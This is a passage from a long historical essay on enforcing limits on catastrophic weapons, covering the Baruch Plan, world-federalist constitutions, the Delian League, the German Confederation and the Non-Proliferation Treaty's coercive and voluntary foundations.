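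In 1947, the Soviets offered periodic inspections of declared plants and said that the inspecting body could decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". They still offered almost nothing on secret plants, which were the main worry. Wu thinks Baruch may have missed a chance by not exploring the offer on voting, though he had resigned by then. The order of disarmament remained a problem even for minor proposals. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* summarizes a draft Soviet directive of November 1948 that called production quotas useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

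### Ten votes to none

At the end of December 1946, the Commission approved a report based largely on the American plan. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Baruch and his staff then resigned. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could still veto the plan, including its proposal to restrict the veto.

The Council sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947. A second report that September again got ten votes, with the Soviet Union now opposed and Poland abstaining. The Commission reported a deadlock in its third report, in May 1948. That summer the Soviets vetoed a Council resolution approving all three reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its resolutions were not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the Assembly suspended the Commission's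 work in November. OSTI's *international control*, an official American history, judges that the plan was already a "dead letter" by early 1947.

### Explanations of the failure

Zaidi and Dafoe describe the plan's failure as "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The causes also reinforced one another, which makes it hard to say how much unequal power contributed.

Stalin's determination to have a bomb is the strongest single explanation for the plan's failure. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Holloway's reading of the cables is consistent with this. Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to how their position looked at the UN, but that does not mean they thought agreement was possible or even desirable.

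If Stalin would have built the bomb whatever the Americans offered, fairer terms would not have saved the plan. But his determination may have been partly a response to the American monopoly. Gromyko added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, and Stalin started his programme in the month that the Americans destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nobody can know what he would have done if no other country had had the bomb.

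The monopoly also made the Americans less willing to bargain. Bush and the chemist James Conant thought the Soviets could have a bomb in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said twenty, and Truman tended to believe him. Wu argues that long estimates like Groves's encouraged the Americans to think they could get international control on their own terms. This fits the idea that a leading state binds itself more readily when it expects to lose its lead soon. The support is weak, though, because Bush and Conant also wanted to keep the bomb until controls were working.

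Soviet resistance to inspection also depended partly on unequal power. Inspectors who found the Soviet Union's uranium mines and reactors would have given a list of targets to the only country with atomic bombs. That danger would have been smaller if both countries had had the bomb, or if neither had. But Stalin had other reasons to keep foreigners out. Wu quotes the historian Adam Ulam, who thought the regime was especially afraid of revealing how weak the war had left it. Equality in atomic weapons would not have removed that fear.

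Washington's friendly majority explains the dispute over the veto better than it explains the plan's failure. Even if the Soviet Union had kept its veto, it would have had to admit inspectors long before the United States gave up its bombs. Soviet flexibility on voting in 1947 did not settle whether inspection or disarmament should come first.

There is also much evidence of insincerity. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost any hope it once had and was negotiating for propaganda, and that Soviet motives were similar. The United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll within weeks of making its offer. Truman's July letter to Baruch is poor evidence of bad faith. He wrote that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm against it, which was roughly the plan's public position. The consultants, at least, seem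 to have believed in their scheme.

Joseph Lieberman suggested in 1970 that Stalin might have admitted inspectors if the United States had accepted a Soviet sphere in Eastern Europe, though Wu points out that nobody can prove or disprove this. Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would probably not have been enough to secure international control. They can imagine success only in very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equality between the two countries in both atomic and conventional forces.

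### What the monopoly could not enforce

Because the Authority never existed, nobody knows whether the United States would have abused its influence over it or kept its promise to disarm. The years of the American nuclear monopoly do offer some evidence about whether the strongest state could force the rule on the second strongest.

Several prominent people wanted the United States to force the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum, under which the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities if the Soviet Union refused. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had also called for the United States to use its atomic monopoly as a threat. The American government never made such a threat. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, it had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it did not know where to aim them. An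 attack would probably have started a general war in which the Soviet army occupied much of Europe, and the American public was tired of fighting. Many officials also thought they had years to spare.

The monopoly thus gave the United States enough power to frighten the Soviet Union but not enough to stop its programme without consequences that Washington found unacceptable. Hart worried about this problem in punishing strong states. With a larger stockpile and better intelligence, the United States might have decided differently, so the case does not prove that a great power can never disarm another by force.

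Wu observes that a country without the bomb could either pay for a long and expensive programme or accept controlled access to atomic technology on terms that the United States had largely written. Many weaker countries were still recovering from the war and could not afford the first option, so their votes for the plan are uncertain evidence that they agreed freely. The votes are also weak evidence of lasting commitment, since Britain and France both voted for the plan and later tested their own bombs, in 1952 and 1960.

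The Commission's second report kept the idea of spreading plants and stockpiles so that no country could gain a military advantage by seizing them. A real balance would probably have required the Authority to build plutonium plants in the Soviet Union, like the one at Hanford that supplied the Nagasaki bomb. The negotiators never agreed on where any of the plants would go.

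## Plans for a world federation and the unions they were modelled on

The Baruch Plan would have put the world's uranium under international control, but punishing a government that seized a plant would still have meant going to war with it. World federalists saw this flaw in every such plan. They wanted a world government that could arrest the minister or engineer who broke its law, much as a national government arrests its own citizens. Most of them took the idea from the founding of the United States.

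### Why punish people instead of states

In the 1780s the thirteen American states had a Congress that could ask them for money and soldiers but could not make them provide either. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay argued for a stronger constitution in *The Federalist* (1787–88), a series of newspaper essays. In the fifteenth essay, Hamilton wrote that a law without a penalty is only advice. He argued that courts can punish people but only an army can punish a state, so a union that makes laws for states must either let them disobey or fight them.

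In the sixteenth essay, Hamilton discussed how unequal power among the states would affect enforcement. He expected a large state that broke the rules to win over some of its neighbours, so the stronger coalition would win the war whether or not it was defending the union. He added that earlier confederacies had rarely tried force "but against the weaker members".

Hamilton's alternative was for federal officers and courts to deal with citizens directly. A state that resents a federal demand for money can ignore it. But if a federal officer collects the tax from each citizen, the state has to obstruct the officer openly. Hamilton thought state politicians would seldom dare to do this, because they would need their own judges and voters to go along with them.

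The twentieth essay, which Madison wrote with Hamilton's help, describes an awkward exception, the Dutch Republic. Madison reported that the Dutch had more than once collected a province's unpaid share "at the point of the bayonet". He thought this was possible only because the province of Holland was stronger than all the others together. He considered it quite impracticable among several states that could each defend themselves. So in his view, coercing states could work only in a union where the strongest member did the coercing and was too strong to be coerced by the others.

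Hart, by contrast, expected punishment to be safest among near-equals. The two views can be reconciled. If thirteen states are equally strong, the others outweigh a violator by twelve to one, which is Hart's point. But someone must first persuade twelve governments to use force, and the violator may resist long enough that they regret doing so.

### Streit's union of democracies

The American journalist Clarence Streit (1939), in *Union Now*, applied Hamilton's argument to the League of Nations, which he had covered from Geneva. He imagined a country where 12 million people vote for a government that breaks League law and 8 million vote against it. Sanctions would hurt both groups equally and would probably drive the opponents to support the government. He thought this had happened in Italy after the League condemned its invasion of Ethiopia in 1935. The League had also watched Italy prepare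 the invasion for nine months without stopping it, because it could not arrest a nation on suspicion as police can arrest a person.

Streit proposed that fifteen democracies form a federal union with a common citizenship, army, currency and postal service, and free trade. He dealt with the largest member through the allocation of seats in his draft constitution.

| Members | Deputies | Senators |
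|---|---|---|
| United States | 126 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 47 | 4 |
| France | 42 | 4 |
| The other twelve together | 62 | 24 |
| Total | 277 | 42 |

Streit printed the first total as 287, but his own figures add up to 277. The American deputies would have needed only 13 more votes for a majority, and Canada and New Zealand together could have supplied them. But in the Senate, the twelve smaller democracies could have stopped any law. Streit also doubted that the Americans would vote together, since party loyalties would divide them as they divide members of Congress from New York. A board of five would hold executive power, so that no single American, Briton or Frenchman had it.

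His treatment of armies probably matters more than the seats. Only the Union could keep standing forces, and its members would have only militias and police. The United States would still have been the richest and most populous member, but it would no longer have had a navy with which to resist a court. The Union would have put its members in the position of the billionaire and the cleaner by taking away the military power that courts cannot overcome.

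The fifteen democracies in Streit's plan governed about 914 million people, of whom he counted only 280 million as self-governing. The rest, in the colonies, would have had no vote in Union elections until the Union judged them ready. South Africa's two deputies would have represented only its white population. Streit argued that admitting India on equal terms would make the Union impossible, and compared this to the American founders' acceptance of slavery for the sake of union. He regarded the Civil War as a vindication of their choice, but Indians might have noted that slavery ended only after seventy years and a war.

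Outsiders also had reason to worry. Streit calculated that the fifteen had more than 60 per cent of the world total on 23 of 30 measures of power, from petroleum to merchant ships. He wanted the Union to admit any country that became a democracy and guaranteed its citizens' basic rights, but countries still outside it would have faced a far stronger power than any that existed. The United States, Britain and France could have founded it by themselves. Smaller democracies would then have faced the choice Gruber describes, between joining on the founders' terms and staying outside a bloc that already existed.

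### The Chicago draft and the Clark–Sohn plan

Later plans covered the whole world. Robert Hutchins, who headed the University of Chicago, led a committee that published a draft world constitution in 1948. Voters would elect one delegate for every million people, and the delegates would choose a legislature of 99. The committee divided the world into nine regions and gave each region nine seats, leaving 18 for candidates from anywhere. The United States and the Soviet Union fell into different regions, and each would have shared its nine seats with other countries. A separate Chamber of Guardians would control the armed forces. The scheme was generous to small countries, but the committee had no way to get either superpower to join.

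The most detailed plan was *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), by Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, who taught law at Harvard. Clark had advised the American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, who sent him home in 1944 with instructions to find a way to "stop the next war and all future wars". The plan would have kept the United Nations but rewritten its Charter to make the General Assembly a legislature with power over disarmament and peace.

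Clark and Sohn's plan gave each country votes according to its population, but fewer votes per person to the largest countries. *Reforming the Central Institutions of the United Nations* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) reports the weights from the plan's 1966 edition.

| Members | Seats each | Seats in total | Share of the Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States | 30 | 120 | 21% |
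| The next eight by population | 15 | 120 | 21% |
| The other 87 countries | Fewer than 15 | 311 | 55% |
| Territories without self-government | – | 17 | 3% |

The twelve largest countries had 71 per cent of the members' population and 42 per cent of the seats. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, had 60 of the 568 seats. According to WFM Canada's *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, a four-fifths vote of the Assembly could make a tribunal's recommendation on a political dispute binding, backed by economic and finally military sanctions. If everybody voted, 114 opponents could block such a decision. The four largest countries together had enough votes to do so, but the United States and the Soviet Union would have needed 54 more.

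Great powers would hardly have accepted those odds while they had armies and vetoes, so Clark and Sohn wanted to take away both. Every country would cut its forces by a tenth each year until only police remained. A volunteer UN Peace Force would replace the national forces, with a standing strength of 200,000 to 600,000 in the later editions and a larger reserve.

*Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) updates these rules and raises the numbers to a standing force of up to 1.2 million and a reserve of up to 2.4 million. Nationals of any one country could make up at most 5 per cent of either component, of its land, sea or air branch, or of that branch's officers. No unit of more than a hundred people could come from a single country. The standing force would have bases in 11 to 20 regions, with 5 to 10 per cent of its strength in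 each, so that a government that seized the nearest bases would gain little. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had wanted to scatter atomic plants for the same reason.

The quotas are a good answer to the fear that one country would capture the Peace Force, but they do less about the years before the force is ready. Suppose a great power starts with 3 million soldiers and cuts 300,000 a year, while the Peace Force grows evenly to 600,000 over the same decade. After eight years, the great power still has 600,000 soldiers and the Peace Force has 480,000. The strongest countries could therefore change their minds until quite late, much as the United States could have under the Baruch Plan. The updated version also bars the Peace Force from having nuclear weapons, so a government that hid a few would be better armed than the force.

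Clark and Sohn did not entirely escape Hamilton's dilemma either. Their world courts could try individuals, but if a government refused to hand over a minister, the UN would have to send in troops. A country also could not avoid the rules by staying out. Lopez-Claros and colleagues propose a Charter based largely on Clark and Sohn's model, in which the Assembly would decide what to do about any non-member that rejected disarmament.

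### Russell and the atomic monopoly

Amending the UN Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council, and none of the federalists could explain why Stalin would agree. Between 1945 and 1948, Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should force him to. Lopez-Claros and colleagues quote Russell's wartime view that wars would end only when it was evident "beyond reasonable doubt" that any aggressor would lose. In November 1945 he told the House of Lords that he pictured St Paul's and the British Museum as heaps of rubble surrounded by corpses.

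Russell reasoned that only an international government with a monopoly of major weapons could make defeat that certain. He would have liked the Soviet Union to join freely but did not expect it to. Once it had its own bombs, he thought, compelling it would mean an atomic war that was destructive to both sides. He therefore wanted the Western powers to set up the government at once, invite the Soviet Union to join and threaten war if it refused. He thought it would probably give way.

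Russell was right that compulsion would soon become much more dangerous. But the threat had to be believable, and the American stockpile was still very small. Even if the threat had worked, the new government would have owed its existence to American bombs, and no other member could have made the Americans give them up. Russell preferred American leadership partly because he expected it to leave more room for free thought than Soviet rule would. He may well have been right in 1948, but he was judging one country's character at one time, and the arrangement was meant to be permanent.

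The first Soviet test ended the monopoly in 1949. By 1955, Russell and Albert Einstein were urging governments to settle all their disputes peacefully.

### The rise and collapse of American support

Most American federalists hoped to persuade governments. Five groups merged in February 1947 to form the United World Federalists, which had nearly 50,000 members at its peak. By 1949, six state legislatures, including California's, had asked for a convention to amend the American constitution so that the country could join a world federal government. That year, 111 members of the House of Representatives, about a quarter of the total, sponsored a resolution calling for the development of the UN into a world federation to be a fundamental aim of American foreign policy.

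Within about two years, little of this was left. The Soviet bomb, the communist victory in China and the outbreak of the Korean War made a shared government with Moscow look absurd or disloyal, and state legislatures began to withdraw their resolutions. Cord Meyer, the first president of the United World Federalists, joined the CIA in 1951. By the time Clark and Sohn published their plan, no mass movement remained to support it.

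The support may never have been as strong as it seemed. Lovin's *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal* quotes the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who wrote in *The Nation* that much enthusiasm for world government was "explicitly anti-Russian". People who wanted a coalition against Moscow could be satisfied with NATO, founded in April 1949, which did not require Americans to obey anyone. Sponsoring a resolution about a distant aim also carries little risk for a politician, so it is poor evidence that Congress would have let a world assembly command American soldiers.

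### Niebuhr on force and community

Niebuhr (1942) divided the people who wrote such plans into idealists, who wanted a single world government, and realists, who doubted that one was possible. His fullest reply to the idealists was *The Illusion of World Government*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1949. He argued that people cannot create a government simply by deciding to have one, and that a government can do only a limited amount to hold a community together.

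The federalists imagined that nations would sign a contract, hand over their weapons and then be safe. Niebuhr thought they had misread American history, because the thirteen states already shared a language and a legal tradition and had fought a war together when they set out to form a "more perfect" union. He argued that a police force works because most people already accept the community's rules, so the police have to deal with only a few. He compared the police to an arm of the community's body and wrote, "If the body is in pieces, the arm cannot integrate it."

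Niebuhr accepted that the world had some common ground. Countries traded, many people felt obligations to foreigners, and everybody had reason to fear atomic war. But he thought that fear of a common enemy had often united peoples, while fear of one another never had. This is his most vulnerable claim, because Hobbes's theory is that people who fear each other will accept a common power. Hobbes's explanation of why they should want one, though, does not answer Niebuhr's question, which was whether people had ever built one out of mutual fear.

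Streit partly answered this by arguing that a union need not start with one culture. German, French and Italian speakers shared a government in Switzerland, as English and French speakers did in Canada. He also cited the Dutch and English of South Africa, although their union excluded most of the population. Law can also build community over time. Many Americans in 1790 felt more loyal to Virginia or Massachusetts than to the United States, but most of their great-grandchildren did not. Niebuhr could still ask what would hold a world government together during its first fifty years.

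His objection is weaker against an authority that controls only one weapon, since people can agree on that without agreeing on much else. But such an authority would still need force to stop a great power, and he thought that force, more than anything else, depended on community.

### What an unadopted plan can prove

Nobody ever tested Streit's Senate or Clark and Sohn's quotas, so neither is evidence that small countries would have been safe. Nor does the plans' failure prove that they would have led to tyranny or that such a plan could never be adopted. In 1782 Rhode Island alone blocked a federal import duty, but by 1789 a new federal government was collecting one.

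Plans can still show which difficulties their designers were unable to avoid. Streit, Clark and Sohn worked on the problem for years, and none of them found a way to bind the strongest countries while leaving them their armies. They removed the inequality first and then designed a government. The hard part is then founding the federation, and for that the plans offer little except persuasion or, in Russell's case, a threat. Evidence about coercion between members that kept their own forces has to come from unions that existed.

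### The Delian League

In 478 BC, after the Greeks drove back a Persian invasion, Athens and many cities around the Aegean formed an alliance to continue the war. Historians call it the Delian League because it kept its treasury on the island of Delos. Members contributed warships or money, and Athens set the amounts and commanded the fleet. The members swore an oath and sank lumps of iron in the sea, apparently to show that the oath would bind them until the iron floated.

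Naxos tried to leave the League around 470 BC. Athens besieged it and forced it back in, and the historian Thucydides calls it the first ally to lose its freedom in breach of the League's rules. Thasos revolted in 465 over a mine and some trading posts that Athens wanted. It held out for more than two years, then had to pull down its walls, surrender its fleet and give up the mine. In 454 the Athenians moved the treasury to Athens. They gave a sixtieth of each year's tribute to their own goddess, and critics accused their leader Pericles of spending the allies' money on temples.

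Athens acquired this control over time. Thucydides partly blames the allies, many of whom disliked military service and chose to pay instead. Athens used the payments to build its own navy, so an ally that revolted had few ships of its own and faced a fleet it had helped pay for. By 431, Athens had 300 seaworthy warships, and among the allies only Chios and the cities of Lesbos still had real fleets. The League itself had thus created part of the inequality in power. An enforcer that collects money from the states it polices may grow stronger every year, so Clark and Sohn had good reason to put the money into a force that no member commanded.

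In 416 BC Athens sent an expedition to Melos, an island that had stayed out of the League. In Thucydides's account, the Athenian envoys refuse to discuss justice because they think it matters only between parties of equal power. Otherwise, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The Melians reply that Athens, too, has an interest in fair dealing, because it may lose one day, and that attacking a neutral will turn other neutrals against it. The envoys say they are more afraid of their own subjects, who would take mercy for weakness. Melos refused to submit, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men they captured and enslaved the women and children.

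Thucydides probably composed much of this conversation himself, so it is better evidence of how an Athenian general understood the empire than of what the envoys said. The expedition itself shows that Athens had come to use its allies to coerce others, since they supplied about half of the 3,000 or so soldiers who landed.

Athens lost its empire when it lost the war in 404. When it founded a second league in 377, it promised in a stone inscription to collect no tribute and station no garrisons, among other things, and the allies got their own council. Athens did not fully keep these promises, and several of the largest allies broke away twenty years later. Still, a weaker Athens had to offer better terms, as Snidal would expect.

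### The German Confederation

The German Confederation, which European governments set up in 1815, had two great powers among its 39 or so members, whereas Athens had no rival inside its league. Austria chaired the Confederation's assembly, the Diet, but Austria and Prussia each had only one of the 17 votes in ordinary business. Each supplied three of the ten corps in the federal army. If a member defied the Diet, the others could send in troops, a procedure called federal execution. In 1863 Saxon and Hanoverian soldiers occupied Holstein in this way, against the wishes of its duke, who was also the king of Denmark.

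Three years later, Austria and Prussia were quarrelling over the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein, which they had taken from Denmark in 1864. Prussian troops marched into Holstein, which Austria was administering, and Austria asked the Diet to mobilize the other members' forces against Prussia. On 14 June 1866 the Diet agreed by nine votes to six. Prussia declared the Confederation at an end, defeated Austria and its allies in seven weeks and annexed four of the states that had opposed it.

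Prussia had about 30 per cent of the population within the Confederation's borders, and Austria, the other great power, opposed it. Prussia still won, because some states backed it, Italy attacked Austria from the south, and the Prussian army was better. Hamilton had predicted this sort of war, in which the strongest coalition wins and the law has little effect on the outcome.

However, the Diet's vote was not the main cause of the war. The Prussian leader, Otto von Bismarck, wanted Austria out of Germany and would probably have found another reason to go to war. The case is stronger evidence that the procedure could not restrain Prussia than that the procedure destroyed the Confederation.

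### The early United States

Virginia, the largest American state, was much less dominant. It had 19 per cent of the population in the 1790 census, or 21 per cent including Kentucky, which was still part of the state. Its share of the free population was only about 14 per cent, barely more than Pennsylvania's.

The new government soon had to use force, and did so roughly as Hamilton had hoped. In 1794 farmers in western Pennsylvania attacked officers collecting a tax on whiskey. President Washington called out almost 13,000 militiamen from four states, including Pennsylvania. The rebels dispersed, a court convicted two men of treason, and Washington pardoned both. Under the old system, the government would have had to demand the money from Pennsylvania and perhaps fight the whole state.

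A state government was harder to deal with. South Carolina declared a federal tariff void in 1832. Congress authorized the president to use troops but also lowered the tariff, and South Carolina, which no other state had joined, backed down. Between December 1860 and June 1861, eleven states seceded, with about 29 per cent of the country's people, more than a third of them enslaved. Bringing them back took a four-year war that killed at least 600,000 people. Federal laws that applied to individuals had postponed the war between states that Hamilton feared, and perhaps prevented several smaller ones, but they could not prevent it once whole state governments had organized an army.

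### Is there a threshold of inequality?

A union may be able to bind its strongest member only if that member is small enough. The comparison below adds Holland and the German Empire, which Prussia led after 1871.

| Union | Strongest member's share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1790 | Virginia, 19% of population | Largest state obeyed common laws |
| German Confederation, 1866 | Prussia, about 30% of population | Broke up in war |
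| Dutch Republic | Holland, about 58% of the common budget | Lasted some two centuries under Holland's leadership |
| German Empire, 1871 | Prussia, about 60% of population | Lasted until defeat in 1918, with Prussia's king as emperor |
| Delian League, 431 BC | Athens, well over half of the warships | Became an empire |

A limit of 25 per cent would separate the United States from the German Confederation, but so would a limit of 20 or 29 per cent. The two cases also fit a different theory, that unions succeed if their laws apply directly to individuals, as American federal law did and the Diet's decisions mostly did not. There are too few cases to tell these explanations apart. The shares also measure different things. Prussia's population gives little reason to think it could beat all the other members combined, and a member's share of a budget does not measure its share of military strength.

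The more unequal unions do not fall apart more often, either. The two in which one member had a clear majority of the money or people lasted a long time, probably because nobody inside them could challenge the leader. The treatment of weaker members varied a good deal. Unlike Naxos, the smaller Dutch provinces were protected by voting rules. Each province had one vote, and major decisions required unanimity, so Holland often had to bargain with provinces that paid a small fraction of what it did.

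The American Civil War is the most direct argument against a fixed threshold. The seceding states of 1861 had almost the same share of the population as Prussia had in 1866, but they lost. The outcome depended on whether the other 70 per cent could stay together, keep fighting and bear the losses, and no one could have predicted that from a table of population shares.

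## Nuclear non-proliferation as a regime enforced by the strong

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments took another two decades to agree on a way to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They reached agreement by letting the states that already had the weapons keep them. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its members kept their armies, and no world body owns their uranium. The treaty is the closest working example of strong states enforcing limits on a catastrophic technology, and nearly every country belongs to it.

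### Two classes of member

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows nuclear weapons only to members that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others build them. All other members promise never to acquire them. In exchange, they keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

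The rules separating armed from unarmed states had to satisfy both groups, because nobody could force the armed states to give up their weapons or the others to give up their right to build them (Carnegie Endowment, 2010). The two superpowers also protected many of the unarmed states. West Germany, for example, could more easily do without a bomb if it trusted the Americans to defend it with theirs.

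Inspections follow the same division. States without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material, which it does by auditing records, installing cameras and seals, and visiting plants. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. Each has offered some civilian facilities for inspection, but the IAEA does not count their warheads. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research institute at Uppsala University, and most of this work is done in states without nuclear weapons.

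Each of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty can block any amendment to it. The other members' main protection is the right to leave on three months' notice, which any state can do if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

The IAEA can expose a violation but cannot punish one. If a country's records do not match what inspectors find, the agency's head reports this to the 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board finds that the country has broken its obligations, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize force. The Council's five permanent members can each veto these measures. They are also the five states that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, so they are the least exposed to inspection.

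Iranian exiles revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran in 2002. IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran had hidden nuclear work, and the agency's Board reported it to the UN Security Council in 2006. Sanctions and years of talks led to a deal in 2015, in which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, even though inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. Iran had no comparable way to penalise the United States for leaving. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, draws the lesson that a major power can withdraw from such an agreement whenever it changes its position.

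The Board has some discretion too. In 2004 South Korea, an American ally, admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not send the case to the Security Council. The milder treatment was defensible because the quantities were tiny and South Korea cooperated, but a country with fewer allies could not have counted on it.

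### How far the bomb has spread

In 1963 President Kennedy said that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. *Durable Institution Under Fire?* (Davis Gibbons and Herzog, 2022) reports that more than 30 states have explored acquiring nuclear weapons, and that delegates negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty expected many more states to build them.

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, the five states it allows to have nuclear weapons had already tested them, and Israel had probably built its first. India, Pakistan and North Korea have since acquired them, a net increase of three nuclear-armed states in almost sixty years. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads and gave them up. Of the roughly 185 states that have joined the treaty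 as non-nuclear-weapon states, only North Korea has gone on to build a nuclear weapon.

That is a much better record than most people expected, but it does not show how much the treaty contributed. States that did not want a bomb lost little by promising not to build one, so members would probably have built fewer than non-members even if the treaty had not changed any state's behaviour. Some earlier statistical studies found little effect for this reason.

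Alliances are an alternative explanation for nuclear restraint. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all had the skill to build bombs, and the United States protected them. In a review for *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Hal Brands wonders how much of their restraint came from American promises and how much from the American troops stationed there. A protector can also threaten to withdraw its protection. In the mid-1970s, the United States made South Korea cancel the purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium, partly by warning that the alliance was at risk.

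American threats may have prevented more countries from building nuclear weapons than the visible cases suggest. The political scientist Nicholas Miller has argued that non-proliferation sanctions look ineffective because the countries that would suffer most from them abandon their weapons programs early or never start them. Sanctions then fall mainly on countries that trade little with the United States and have already decided to accept the losses. Under the compliance condition, a state with a high L obeys before anyone punishes it, so historians observe punishments mostly in cases where L was too low.

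Strong states also control what others can buy. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that competition among suppliers makes nuclear technology easier to obtain unless someone restrains the suppliers, and that the United States and the Soviet Union together blocked this route to the bomb. She thinks the conditions for doing so may be eroding. Limiting supplies takes less force than bombing a plant, but it works only while few countries can make the equipment.

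The Non-Proliferation Treaty, alliances and threats probably depended on one another. Under the treaty, Washington could ask allies to meet a common standard without singling them out, and those allies had some assurance that their neighbours were under the same pressure. Inspections showed everyone which states to press. Even with many more cases, it would be hard to say how much each factor contributed to non-proliferation.

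### Coe and Vaynman on superpower collusion

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) argue that the treaty needed both coercion and voluntary compliance. In their view, the superpowers had to coerce a few determined states, and could do so only because most states complied voluntarily. Each of the two usual scholarly accounts therefore describes half of the arrangement. One treats the treaty as a grand bargain, in which most states freely gave up the bomb in return for benefits, and the other as a cartel, in which the superpowers forced a discriminatory rule on everyone else.

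Suppose, using invented numbers, that twenty countries could build a bomb, that stopping a determined one costs 4, and that two superpowers each gain 15 if none of the twenty succeeds. Stopping all twenty would cost 80, far more than the superpowers' joint gain of 30. But if sixteen are content to do without the bomb as long as their rivals do too, only four need coercion, at a cost of 16. Neither superpower would bear that cost alone for a gain of 15, but each would bear half of it. The sixteen hold back only because they expect somebody to stop the other four.

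Sharing the work of enforcement also protected each superpower from being exploited by the other. If Washington had restrained its allies while Moscow quietly armed its own, the Americans would have been enforcing a rule that hurt them. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s but still hoped to gain from giving nuclear weapons to selected clients. The superpowers changed their minds after France and China built bombs and became much harder to control. They then pressed other states to join the treaty, reacted together to suspicious activity and refused to help countries that wanted weapons. In 1977, for instance, the Soviet Union told the United States about an apparent nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Both applied pressure, and South Africa did not test.

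Coe and Vaynman call this "collusion" because the two governments partly concealed it and it left some states worse off. They tested the theory on data about how the superpowers reacted to states that refused to join the treaty or broke it, and concluded that the regime had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

Historians have accepted the collusion more readily than the explanation for it. Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in *Article Review Forum 68*, thinks Moscow worried above all about West Germany. He quotes a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. Nuti also gives more weight to the Soviet Union's new ability to devastate the United States, which gave both governments a reason to stabilize Europe. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*,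 likewise argues that the two governments used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, partly because they feared that losing it would make war between them more likely.

The United States and the Soviet Union made exceptions for states that were friendly or useful to them. The Soviet Union did not criticize India's nuclear test in 1974, since West Germany had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and India could help to balance China. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, then the defence secretary, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but that "we will now set that aside for the time being". The United States also reached an understanding with Israel that Israel would neither test a weapon nor announce that it had one. Such understandings were probably a way to limit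 the damage, as some scholars argue, but a hostile state would not have received the same offer.

Four countries besides the original five have nuclear weapons today, and each had a great power that tolerated it or stood in the way of punishing it. For North Korea, that power was China. When one of two great powers has a higher priority than enforcing non-proliferation, small states can acquire nuclear weapons.

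One dominant power might tolerate fewer exceptions than two great powers did. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that the end of the Cold War strengthened American efforts against proliferation, because states that refused to join could no longer play the superpowers off against each other. The world is now moving towards several rival great powers, which Davis Gibbons and Herzog think could weaken enforcement. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) expect American policy to lose force because the balance of power is worsening, American politics is polarized, and other countries see the United States as less legitimate.

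### Disarmament without an enforcer

Article VI is the part of the bargain that weak states would have to enforce on strong ones. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but nearly all of the cuts came from deals between Washington and Moscow, each of which wanted the other to disarm and checked the results itself. Little evidence suggests that pressure from states without nuclear weapons caused the cuts. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warned that a three-way arms race with China was approaching.

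States without nuclear weapons once had some leverage because the treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether and for how long to extend it. They could have renewed it for short periods and made each renewal depend on progress towards disarmament. In 1995, after heavy American lobbying, they extended it indefinitely in return for a set of non-binding commitments. The extension made the treaty less likely to collapse, but it also removed the only regular occasion on which states without nuclear weapons could threaten to let it lapse.

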